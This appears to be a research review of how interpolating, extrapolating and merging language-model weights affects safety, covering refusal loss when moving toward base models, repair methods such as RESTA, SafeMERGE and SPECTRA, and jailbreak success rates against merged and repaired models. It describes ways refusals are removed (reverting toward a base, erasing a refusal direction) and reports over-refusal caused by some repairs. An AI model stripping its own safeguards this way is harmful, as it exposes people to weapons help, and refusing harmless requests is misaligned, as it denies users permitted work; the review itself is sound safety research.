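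WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It tests whether a model knows the right answer, and a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still pick it. The flat scores are therefore compatible with any refusal rate, and scores should stay flat if refusal training affects only whether a model shares its knowledge.

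### Is a merge at least as safe as its base?

Hu and colleagues argue that an openly released base model sets a "safety floor". They reason that because anyone can already download it, a merge adds no new risk to the world and is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The first claim is about what people can do, and the second is about how the merged model behaves.

The claim about added risk is plausible when both parent models are public. Merging them takes no training and no GPU, so an attacker could make the halfway model themselves. An attacker could also erase the refusal direction from the aligned model, as Arditi and colleagues did, and keep more of its skill. Publishing a merge still saves people the effort, and it can reach users who never intended to remove safeguards. The argument does not apply to a company that keeps its base model private and releases only a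 merge, because the public then has no base model to compare it with.

Even if the base model is public, a partly reverted model could do more harm than the base. A model's potential for harm depends on its ability as well as its willingness to comply, and the two can change at different points on the path between the aligned model and its base. Suppose a base model complies with 80% of harmful requests, but only 20% of those answers are usable, so it gives usable help on 16% of requests. Its aligned version complies with 2%, and 90% of those answers are usable, which makes 1.8%. If a merge of the two complies with 50%, and 60% of those answers are usable, it gives usable help on 30% of requests, almost twice the base model's figure.

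Those compliance rates are invented, but the growth in ability was measured. At $\lambda = 0.5$, Gemma 3 12B scored 48% on IFEval and 43% on MATH, compared with 19% and 16% for its base. Whether this model is more dangerous than the base depends on how many refusals it has recovered by that point, which neither safety test measured. Some of Laubrock's hybrid models scored outside their parents' range, so a merge's behaviour may not lie between that of its parents.

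The table contains small exceptions. Every Qwen merge scored below its base on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and most merges of both models scored above their bases on WMDP, by up to 2.6 points. The ToxiGen gaps could be chance. The WMDP gaps resemble the gains on MMLU-Pro, possibly because a merge that answers more knowledge questions correctly also answers more hazardous ones correctly.

For someone deciding whether to deploy a halfway merge, the right comparison is with the aligned model rather than the base, because the merge would normally replace the aligned model and its users need to know how much safety it has lost. Hu and colleagues advise rigorous safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

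### Refusal along the path

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusals directly. They interpolated between Llama 2 7B and its chat version in 20 steps and gave each model 80 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

With the chat template, attack success stayed at the chat model's low level for the first part of the path back to the base. One would expect this delay if the chat model refuses these requests by a wide margin.

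Results at the base-model end of the path are harder to interpret. The base model appeared safer with the chat template than without it, partly because it repeated the template's safety instructions, which the keyword search wrongly counted as refusals. The true difference in safety between the base and aligned models was therefore larger than the curve with the template shows.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used the same pair of Llama 2 models and compared the internal state for each request with the average states for safe and unsafe requests. The states for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1.5. As a model moves back toward its base, this gap can therefore shrink steadily for some distance before any answer changes, which helps explain a flat stretch in behavior.

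*Navigating the Safety Landscape* is better known for a different experiment, which added random changes to the weights of four chat models and so isn't evidence about interpolation. Each model kept its refusals under small changes, then lost them in a steplike drop as the changes grew. The paper calls the region where the models stayed safe a "safety basin". Scores on knowledge tests declined gradually over the same changes.

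*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the point as a general warning that safety collapses at the edge of the basin with little gradual decline. But the width of the basin in random directions is no guide to how far one can safely move towards the base. A random direction among billions of weights is almost perpendicular to $\Delta$, so random noise leaves the post-training change in place and disturbs everything around it, whereas interpolation removes the change itself. The two kinds of movement also differ in size. Peng and colleagues tried random changes up to half as large as the weights, while the whole distance from aligned model to base was only 1% to 13% of the weights' size in the pairs Altaf measured.

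Even random changes need not cause a steep drop in safety. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied them to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and reports that safety fell more slowly after its own method had been used to restore refusals. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also affects a model's resistance to random changes. Peng and colleagues measured this resistance as an average safety margin, on a scale where 100 would mean that no attack ever succeeded. Removing the system prompt lowered the score of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 74 to 21. A sweep of $\lambda$ with one system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same models with another.

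One might hope to guarantee safety by staying close to the aligned model. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the rate of unsafe answers, and suppose it can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance in the weights. Then

$$|R(\lambda) - R(1)| \le L\,(1-\lambda)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for models that stay near their starting point, and explains why the bound does not certify safety. Its experiments do not estimate $L$, which could be very large. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, its answers can change abruptly, so such an $L$ may not exist.

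In the best direct evidence, then, alignment holds at first and is then lost as the model moves back toward its base, but this evidence covers only one pair of models from 2023 and one set of plain requests. Disguised requests would probably start to succeed sooner, because the aligned model refuses them by a smaller margin. Tests with existing jailbreaks can overstate a merged model's safety. In Peng and colleagues' test, 4 of 6 published jailbreaks worked on Llama 2 Chat, but they failed much more often after slight random changes to the weights. Attackers had tuned these prompts to the original model's exact weights. A merged model might resist them for the same reason and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks made for it.

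### Going beyond the aligned model

The same formula allows $\lambda$ above 1, which exaggerates what post-training changed. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this improves models, while Hu and colleagues report that it ruins them.

Zheng and colleagues did not start from a base model. They took an SFT model $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ and the model $\theta_{\text{pref}}$ that DPO or RLHF had made from it, then continued in the same direction:

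$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{pref}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

This corresponds to $\lambda = 1 + \alpha$ on the path from the SFT model to the preference-trained model. They used a separate reward model to choose $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for each model. All 12 models they tested improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, and on MT-Bench, where it grades conversations.

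Some of the improvement came from longer answers. InternLM2 20B's plain win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.1% to 46.2%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. The largest length-corrected gain was 4.5 points, for Tülu 2 DPO 70B.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gains arise because preference training stops too soon, partly due to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model. If quality is still rising at $\lambda = 1$, a little more of the same weight change should help. In a controlled test using only 20% of the usual data for DPO, extrapolation raised the corrected win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all the data. With 40% of the data, even a small extrapolation made the answers much longer and gave a smaller gain, apparently because it amplified a length bias the model had learned in training.

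Hu and colleagues extrapolated the whole change from base to aligned model in Gemma 3 12B.

| $\lambda$ | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 77.1% | 55.8% | 39.8% |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| 1.2 | 71.4% | 52.8% | 36.7% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.6% | 11.6% |

The loss at 1.1 was small, but by 2 the model had lost nearly all its ability in mathematics, and its MMLU-Pro score was close to chance.

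The different starting points probably explain most of the disagreement. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the base version of Mistral 7B through its instruction-tuned version, the reward fell. They used the same reward model as in their main experiments, so a difference in scoring cannot explain the drop. They suggest that the change from the base to the SFT model does not move it towards what people prefer, so extending that change does not help.

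How far the weights move may matter as much as the direction. In the model sequences Qi and colleagues examined, the change from RL was at most 17% as large as the total change from the base. Extrapolating a change of that size by half moves the weights by 8.5% of the total, which is less than the smallest step Hu and colleagues took past the aligned model. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is rough. Separating the two explanations would require extrapolating both kinds of change by the same distance in the same model.

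General chat benchmarks do not measure whether an extrapolated model refuses more harmful requests. Jain and colleagues tested this in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where certain combinations of task and text counted as unsafe and a special token stood for a refusal. They extrapolated only the change from safety training, starting from a model that could already follow instructions. With supervised safety training, extrapolating as far as $\lambda = 1.5$ made jailbreaks less successful and hardly affected performance on safe inputs. They did not see the same improvement with DPO or unlearning (training a model away from unwanted answers), which already resisted jailbreaks better. This fits the idea that extrapolation helps when training has stopped too early. But a real aligned model extrapolated past $\lambda = 1$ could also start refusing harmless requests, and experiments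 on an artificial language are a weak test of that risk.

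## Restoring lost safety with weights from an aligned model

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, such as medical dialogues or code, and find that it answers harmful requests it used to refuse. This can happen even if the data contains nothing harmful. Since they still have the aligned model, they can try to repair the new one by restoring some of the aligned weights or adding a difference calculated from them. Such repairs need little or no further training of the fine-tuned model, but they may undo what the fine-tuning taught it.

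### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, the method that LSSF later used as a comparison. They assumed that fine-tuning does two things to an aligned model at once:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - c\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{task}}$ is the useful change, and the last term is a step backwards along a safety vector $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$ to the result leaves damage of $-(c-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$, which is zero when $\gamma = c$.

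$\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is hard to isolate because subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives a vector that contains helpfulness as well as safety. So Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the resulting unsafe model's weights from the aligned model's. They calculated one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused them for every task with $\gamma = 0.5$.

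They tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it on general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, on code and on mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2% of their 550 harmful questions. Full fine-tuning raised this to 22% on average and LoRA to 34%, and adding the safety vector lowered these rates to 5% and 13%. The vector reduced task scores by about 0.1 points with full fine-tuning and 0.8 points with LoRA. The 100 questions used to make the vector came from the same set of 550, which favours the method. But on a separate benchmark with other topics, the vector cut unsafe answers after full fine-tuning from 10.6% to 1.5%, the same rate as the original model.

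For the models fully fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions, the vector removed 79% of the added unsafe answers when the questions were in English, but only 61% when the same questions were in Vietnamese.

The formula also shows a practical weakness, because the right $\gamma$ depends on $c$, which differs between fine-tuned models and isn't known in advance. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and has to repair all of them with one setting. One customer trains on harmful examples and another on summaries of conversations. Raising RESTA's strength increased safe answers from the first customer's model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but reduced the second customer's summarization score from 50.4% to 6.3%. Deliberately harmful training is a harsher test than the ordinary fine-tuning RESTA was designed for, but a provider would face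 both kinds of customer.

Much of this loss came from the choice of vector rather than from adding one. Li and colleagues trained a better vector by alternating two steps. They fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model slightly further on harmful and ordinary data, which eroded its safety, and then trained a LoRA adapter to restore the copy's refusals while preserving its ordinary answers. With this adapter in place of its usual vector, RESTA reached 97.8% safe answers and a summarization score of 46.3%. Because the adapter learned directly from examples of refusal, it could also make a model refuse too much, and the task scores are a poor test of that. Li and colleagues left tests on borderline requests and on attacks designed to defeat the repair to future work.

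### Averaging with the aligned parent

A simpler repair needs no harmful data and no safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model it came from. This is again interpolation, now starting from the aligned model and keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight change from fine-tuning.

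Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA on reasoning, medical dialogue, coding and tool use, three times each. They chose $\alpha$ by task performance on held-out data. Averaging often brought attack success on plain harmful requests close to the aligned model's level, and task performance stayed about the same or improved. Dropout and weight decay, two standard regularization methods, helped only slightly. Averaging also restored most of the performance Llama had lost on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

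Keeping only part of the weight change from fine-tuning can preserve a larger share of the new skill than of the damage, if the skill grows faster than the damage at first. For example, if 60% of the weight change already gives 95% of the skill, the remaining 40% mostly adds damage. In that case, though, training for less time or with a lower learning rate might work equally well, and Farn and colleagues did not compare against either.

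### Giving a domain expert an alignment vector

Some specialist models have no aligned parent because their developers trained them directly from a base model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) proposed MergeAlign for this case. MergeAlign takes an expert and a general aligned model trained from the same base, subtracts the base weights from each, and adds both differences to the base at full strength (task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$). The aligned model's difference, called the alignment vector, includes all of post-training, even the helpfulness that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to keep out. That may be an advantage for an expert that never learned to be an assistant.

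The MergeAlign experiments used medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B, with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned model. The merged medical model answered 99.7% of about 3,000 test prompts safely and scored 61.3% on medical benchmarks. Training the medical model with ORPO, a form of preference training, instead of merging it gave 89.6% on safety and 58.6% on the medical benchmarks when all the weights were updated, and 81.5% and 59.8% with LoRA. A dataset with more informative examples of safe answers raised the LoRA scores to 86.1% and 60.3%, so part of MergeAlign's lead probably comes from Meta's better alignment data.

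Merging the same two models with SLERP gave similar domain scores but about 10% less safety. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that interpolating all the weights causes interference. A simpler explanation is that SLERP at the halfway point, like plain averaging, keeps only about half of each vector, whereas MergeAlign keeps both in full.

Merging at full strength also carries risk. MergeAlign made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of skill, but it made Qwen2.5-Math 7B both less safe and worse at mathematics. DARE with a 50% drop rate helped, but not enough to fix the model. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to weight changes. That would explain the lost skill but not the lost safety, which looks more like interference between two sets of weight changes.

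### Repairing only the layers that have drifted

If fine-tuning damages safety in only some layers, a repair could leave the others alone and keep more of the new skill. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, do this for models fine-tuned with LoRA. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the task, which gives an update $\Delta W_f$ for each adapted matrix.
2. Train a second adapter on harmful requests with safe answers, which gives an update $\Delta W_s$ for the same matrix. This adapter can serve every later task.
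3. Subtract the base model's matrix from the aligned model's to get $V$, and calculate

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f)$$

4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold, replace the task update with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$. Otherwise keep $\Delta W_f$ as it is.

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the best $\alpha$ was usually 0.7 or 0.8, so even a repaired matrix keeps most of its task update.

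The formula for $\rho$ cannot detect whether an update opposes the safety direction, because reversing $\Delta W_f$ also reverses $C\,\Delta W_f$ and leaves the cosine unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless interpret a low $\rho$ as a sign that the update is perpendicular or opposed to that direction. If $V$ is the two-by-two matrix from the SVD example, an update of $-V$ would completely undo alignment in that matrix, yet its $\rho$ is 0.97 and the test would pass it as safe. At best, the test measures whether an update acts along the patterns that alignment changed. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates both have strong effects in those patterns.

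Even so, the results are good. The table compares SafeMERGE with RESTA, which changes every adapter. The figure for harmful answers is the share of responses to the DirectHarm benchmark that a safety classifier flagged.

| Model and task | Task score: aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE | Harmful answers: aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 22.7% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
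| Llama 2 7B, PubMedQA | 55.2% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 72.2% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 74.4% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 70.1% | 60.7% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, PubMedQA | 73.6% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 18.5% | 8.5% |
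| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PubMedQA | 73.2% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 79.5% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 11.1% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task gain, while RESTA lost about half of it or more in every row, far more than Bhardwaj and colleagues measured. Djuhera and colleagues had to rebuild the safety vector from other harmful data, so the vector may again be the problem. They also tested full merging with the aligned parent, and the merged Qwen2.5 model scored 65.7% on GSM8K. But the formula they give adds half of the aligned weights to the fine-tuned ones instead of averaging the two, so this result is weak evidence about Farn and colleagues' method. Raising SafeMERGE's own threshold until it merges every adapter gives a closer comparison. As more adapters were merged, safety improved and task scores fell.

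In six of the eight rows, the repaired model is safer than the aligned model was before fine-tuning. SafeMERGE does more than restore lost safety because its second adapter adds new safety training, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use the same kind of data. Its advantage over one such method is modest. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data left 12.0% harmful answers on average, compared with 8.9% for SafeMERGE, with task scores at most 1.1 points lower.

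The depths of the selected layers can't be compared with those of the blocks that Zong and colleagues found by swapping, because the published results give only the number of layers selected. That number was 28 of 64 adapters in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The adapters covered only the query and value matrices of attention, whereas in Zong and colleagues' transplants the MLP matrices accounted for most refusals and attention for few. These findings are compatible because the MLP weights never changed in the models with adapters, so changing attention alone was enough to weaken refusal, and repairing attention was enough to bring it back.

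It is also unclear how much it matters which adapters are merged. Merging only eight made the models much less harmful. Choosing adapters by the size of their update worked far worse than the cosine test, but Djuhera and colleagues did not try choosing the same number at random.

### Separating instruction following from task skill

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, instead choose layers to separate a new skill from instruction following. They argue that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model reinforces instruction following along with the new skill, so adding several such task vectors accumulates the instruction-following part. In each layer, they compare the change from the base model to the instruction-tuned model with the change from the base model to the fine-tuned model. They treat layers where the two changes are similar as carrying instruction following,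 and layers where they differ as carrying the task. They then shrink or drop the task vector in the similar layers.

In Gemma 2 9B, the layers that looked most task-specific mostly came after layer 20. Chen and colleagues merged vectors for mathematics, coding and compliance with harmful requests. Their method scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 82.4% for ordinary task arithmetic, and did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. In Llama 3 8B, it raised the mathematics score from 66% to 73% but lowered the coding score from 30% to 24%.

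The similarity measure has a simpler interpretation than theirs. The second difference is the first plus the task vector, so the two are similar wherever fine-tuning changed little. If the task vector is perpendicular to the instruction difference, a cosine of 0.95 means that the task vector is about a third as large as the instruction difference. Dropping layers above 0.95 therefore keeps the layers where fine-tuning made a relatively large change, whatever the purpose of that change.

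To improve safety, Chen and colleagues subtracted the vector of an uncensored Llama 3 from five models for other languages. This is the same as adding a RESTA vector, but only in selected layers. With the 0.95 threshold, they kept only about 10% of the layer vectors, yet harmfulness fell further than with the whole vector, and scores in each language stayed close to the original. They report harmfulness scores below 2 for every language on a scale from 1 to 5, but also a fall from 3.60 to 2.57 for German, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

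### Strengthening the aligned model's refusal direction

All these repairs add or average weight differences. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the refusal direction instead. They find the direction $r$ in the aligned model, as Arditi and colleagues did, and then change two matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix:

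$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,r^{\top}\,\Pi\,W$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps the output patterns that are strongest when the model processes harmful requests. If the original output is $h = Wx$, the new one is $h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$. This edit is the reverse of erasing a direction, since it amplifies any component along $r$ already present in those patterns. If there is none, the output stays the same. The method, called SPECTRA, needs no gradient training, although the researchers tuned $\alpha$ and the rank of $\Pi$ for each model.

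They repaired five public models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows attack success before and after the repair. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. TAP and GPTFuzz rewrite the request without access to the weights. The last column covers plain harmful requests about the model's own field.

| Model | GCG | TAP | GPTFuzz | Harmful requests in its field |
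|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 15% → 13% | 17% → 7% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8% → 8% | 8% → 7% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 69% → 7% | 20% → 5% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 65% → 0% | 72% → 7% |

Chhabra and colleagues ran the GCG search again on the repaired models, so the improvement does not come from using attacks tuned to the old weights. The repair holds up well for Gemma, but an attacker with the weights still succeeds almost half the time against the legal and financial versions of Llama.

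Before any repair, all three Llama models refused every one of 100 plain requests from AdvBench, but GCG jailbreaks succeeded against them 31% to 66% of the time. A test with only plain requests would have missed this weakness. Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both left jailbreaks out of their tests of the other repairs, so those tests may not have detected a similar weakness.

Most of the models lost little skill. The exception was the financial Gemma model, which gained the most safety but lost 5 points on a reading test and 3.5 on a test of logical inference.

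The methods differ more clearly in over-refusal. SPECTRA changed the rate of false refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. When Chhabra and colleagues applied SafeMERGE, a rival method, to the same five models, the rate rose by 11 to 19 points. SafeMERGE's developers, Djuhera and colleagues, might have tuned it better, but they did not measure over-refusal. Its good scores on mathematics and medical questions don't rule out over-refusal on ordinary instructions.

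### Does the original alignment come back?

A repaired model may refuse because its original safety mechanism works again, or because the repair taught it a new habit of refusing. Several results suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the original mechanism in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Adding a fixed prefix, without changing the weights, cut attack success from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 60% to 2% in another. A model cannot learn which requests are harmful from a prefix, so it must still have been able to recognize them.

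SPECTRA's success is further evidence of this, since it can only amplify a signal that is already there. In the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were still distinguishable but less clearly than before, and that the layer that SPECTRA edits wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction. Almost all of that loss came from weaker input from earlier layers rather than from the layer's own weights. The edit therefore compensates for damage elsewhere in the network without repairing it, which may be why some attacks still work.

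Of these repairs, only averaging with the parent moves every weight back towards its aligned value. The best evidence that it restores more than refusal is that instruction following also recovers. SafeMERGE and Li and colleagues' adapter instead rely on training with new examples of safe answers, so a model repaired with them can refuse at least as often as its parent but differ in which requests it refuses.

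## Merging several fine-tuned models

RESTA, SafeMERGE and similar repairs start from an aligned parent and are meant to restore its refusals. People who merge several specialists usually want to combine skills instead, for example by merging a chat model, a mathematics model and a coding model fine-tuned from the same base. Each parent also brings its own way of handling harmful requests, which a specialist's developers may never have tested.

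In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that when they merged aligned models with a misaligned one, popular merging methods passed on the misalignment along with the expertise. Some methods choose the merging weights by testing them on sample data. If the samples cover only the specialists' subjects, refusals don't affect the choice. Hammoud and colleagues added safety examples so that the search also maximized refusals of harmful requests, and this made the merged models safer. But the search only sets how much of each model goes into the merge, so it can't separate a specialist's skill from its tendency to comply with harmful requests if the same weight changes produce both.

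### Weights that matter for both safety and skill

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in individual weights (which they call neurons), as Wei and colleagues did. They suggest two problems. First, methods such as TIES keep the largest weight changes, which may not be the ones safety depends on. Second, the weights that matter for safety may also matter for mathematics or code, so the parent models' changes conflict in those weights.

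Their own method has three steps:

1. Score every weight in the starting model and in each fine-tuned model, using examples of the task. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss, $|\theta \odot \nabla\mathcal{L}|$, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. For each task, list the weights that score highly in both models.
3. Strike out any weight that is on more than one task's list, then add each task vector only at the weights still on its own list.

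Like Wei and colleagues' scores, these scores reflect the whole weight, not just the change from fine-tuning.

The table shows attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for five pairs of parents.

| Models merged | Chat model | Specialist | Task arithmetic | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat and mathematics | 21.5% | 42.0% | 26.5% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat and code | 21.5% | 61.3% | 38.0% | 45.0% | 14.8% |
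| Mistral 7B, chat and mathematics | 54.8% | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat and mathematics | 28.3% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 39.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat and code | 28.3% | 15.5% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 14.8% |

Llama 3 models merged with task arithmetic or TIES answer harmful requests at rates between those of their parents. The Llama 2 coding merge, however, answered them about nine points more often than either parent, a gap much larger than the sampling error of about 2.5 points on each rate (400 requests). On SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests, the TIES merge of this pair had an attack success rate of 44%, compared with 32% and 12% for its parents. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that merging models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model.

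LED-Merging produced the safest model in every pair, but the merged models lost a lot of mathematical ability. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of utility, and a merge of all three Llama 3 models scores 52.4% on GSM8K. That is about a third lower than either the mathematics specialist (79.0%) or the chat model (81.1%) scored on its own. In the Mistral pair, LED-Merging scored 50.3%, about the same as the chat model's 50.2% and far below the specialist's 75.4%. In the Llama 2 mathematics pair it scored 44.0%, below both parents. Coding held up better in Llama 3, where the merge of chat and code scored 37.8% on HumanEvalPack, compared with the specialist's 42.7%.

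In an experiment with the Mistral pair, the model merged without the third step scored 72.9% on GSM8K, almost as much as the specialist, but attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time. Adding that step, which excludes the shared weights, cut attack success to 16% but eliminated the gain in mathematics. So the method makes the merged model safer largely by leaving out changes that the specialist's skill depends on.

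The choice of weights still matters. Ma and colleagues also tried listing weights that scored highly only in the starting model or only in the fine-tuned one. These variants scored between 50% and 54% on GSM8K, about the same as the full method, but their attack success rates were 35% and 58%. None of the tests measured over-refusal, so some of the safety could come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

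Ma and colleagues also compared the top 20% of weights for safety with the top 20% for mathematics or code in each layer of Llama 3. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists of this size would score 0.11. They report substantial overlap in most layers, and more in attention than in the MLP, as Wei and colleagues found in Llama 2. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports that most of the loss in general ability during alignment training came from updating a small group of attention heads, and that skipping those updates reduced the loss without making the model less safe. The two findings are compatible because two tasks can rely on the same weight without needing to move it in opposite directions.

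### Refusal survives while harm grading fails

Merging can also weaken safety behaviours other than refusal. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two models that had learned different safety behaviours. Both started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned (the paper calls it the base model). The first learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. Some of these prompts state the harmful aim openly, while others disguise it or wrap it in role-play. The second learned to refuse jailbreaks, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Choudhary and colleagues trained all the parameters of both models with identical settings, then merged the models in four ways, weighting them equally each time.

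They later repeated everything with a second refusing model, trained on only 9,000 examples to match the grading model. The table shows the results of both runs. "Grading" is the share of prompts that received the correct grade, and the other columns are the shares of jailbreaks refused and of harmless requests not refused.

| Model | Grading, full data | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless answered | Grading, matched data | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless answered |
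|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B IT | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
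| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

With the full data, every merge kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all the grading. Someone who tested the merged models only on jailbreaks would have concluded that safety had survived. SLERP and plain averaging gave nearly identical results, as expected for such closely related models.

Choudhary and colleagues looked for the cause in the two models' task vectors. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, which is more than unrelated changes to a billion weights would give but far too little for either to cancel the other. However, the refusing model's vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's. In each layer, its norm was between 0.84 and 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading model's. If one of two perpendicular vectors is 4.5 times as long as the other,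 it supplies 95% of the squared norm of their sum.

This explains the TIES results well, because TIES favours larger changes and resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusing model. It explains plain averaging less well, because averaging keeps exactly half of the grading vector however long the refusal vector is. Half of the refusal vector was enough for almost nine-tenths of the gain in refusals, as one would expect if the refusing model refused most jailbreaks by a wide margin. Half of the grading vector may not be enough for grading, even without a second model. Averaging the grading model with the original Gemma would test this, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report such a test.

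The grading scores are also hard to interpret because they are so low. Picking one of the four grades at random would be right 25% of the time, and all the merges did worse. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, presumably because it hardly ever answered in the required form. The merged models may likewise have refused or replied in some other way instead of giving a wrong grade. If so, they might still represent how harmful a prompt is without reporting it, much as Laubrock's models held information about a text's author that their answers did not reflect. The paper's title describes refusal overwriting recognition, but the experiment measured only the answers. The grading model's refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that responds to a jailbreak with a grade has neither refused nor helped.

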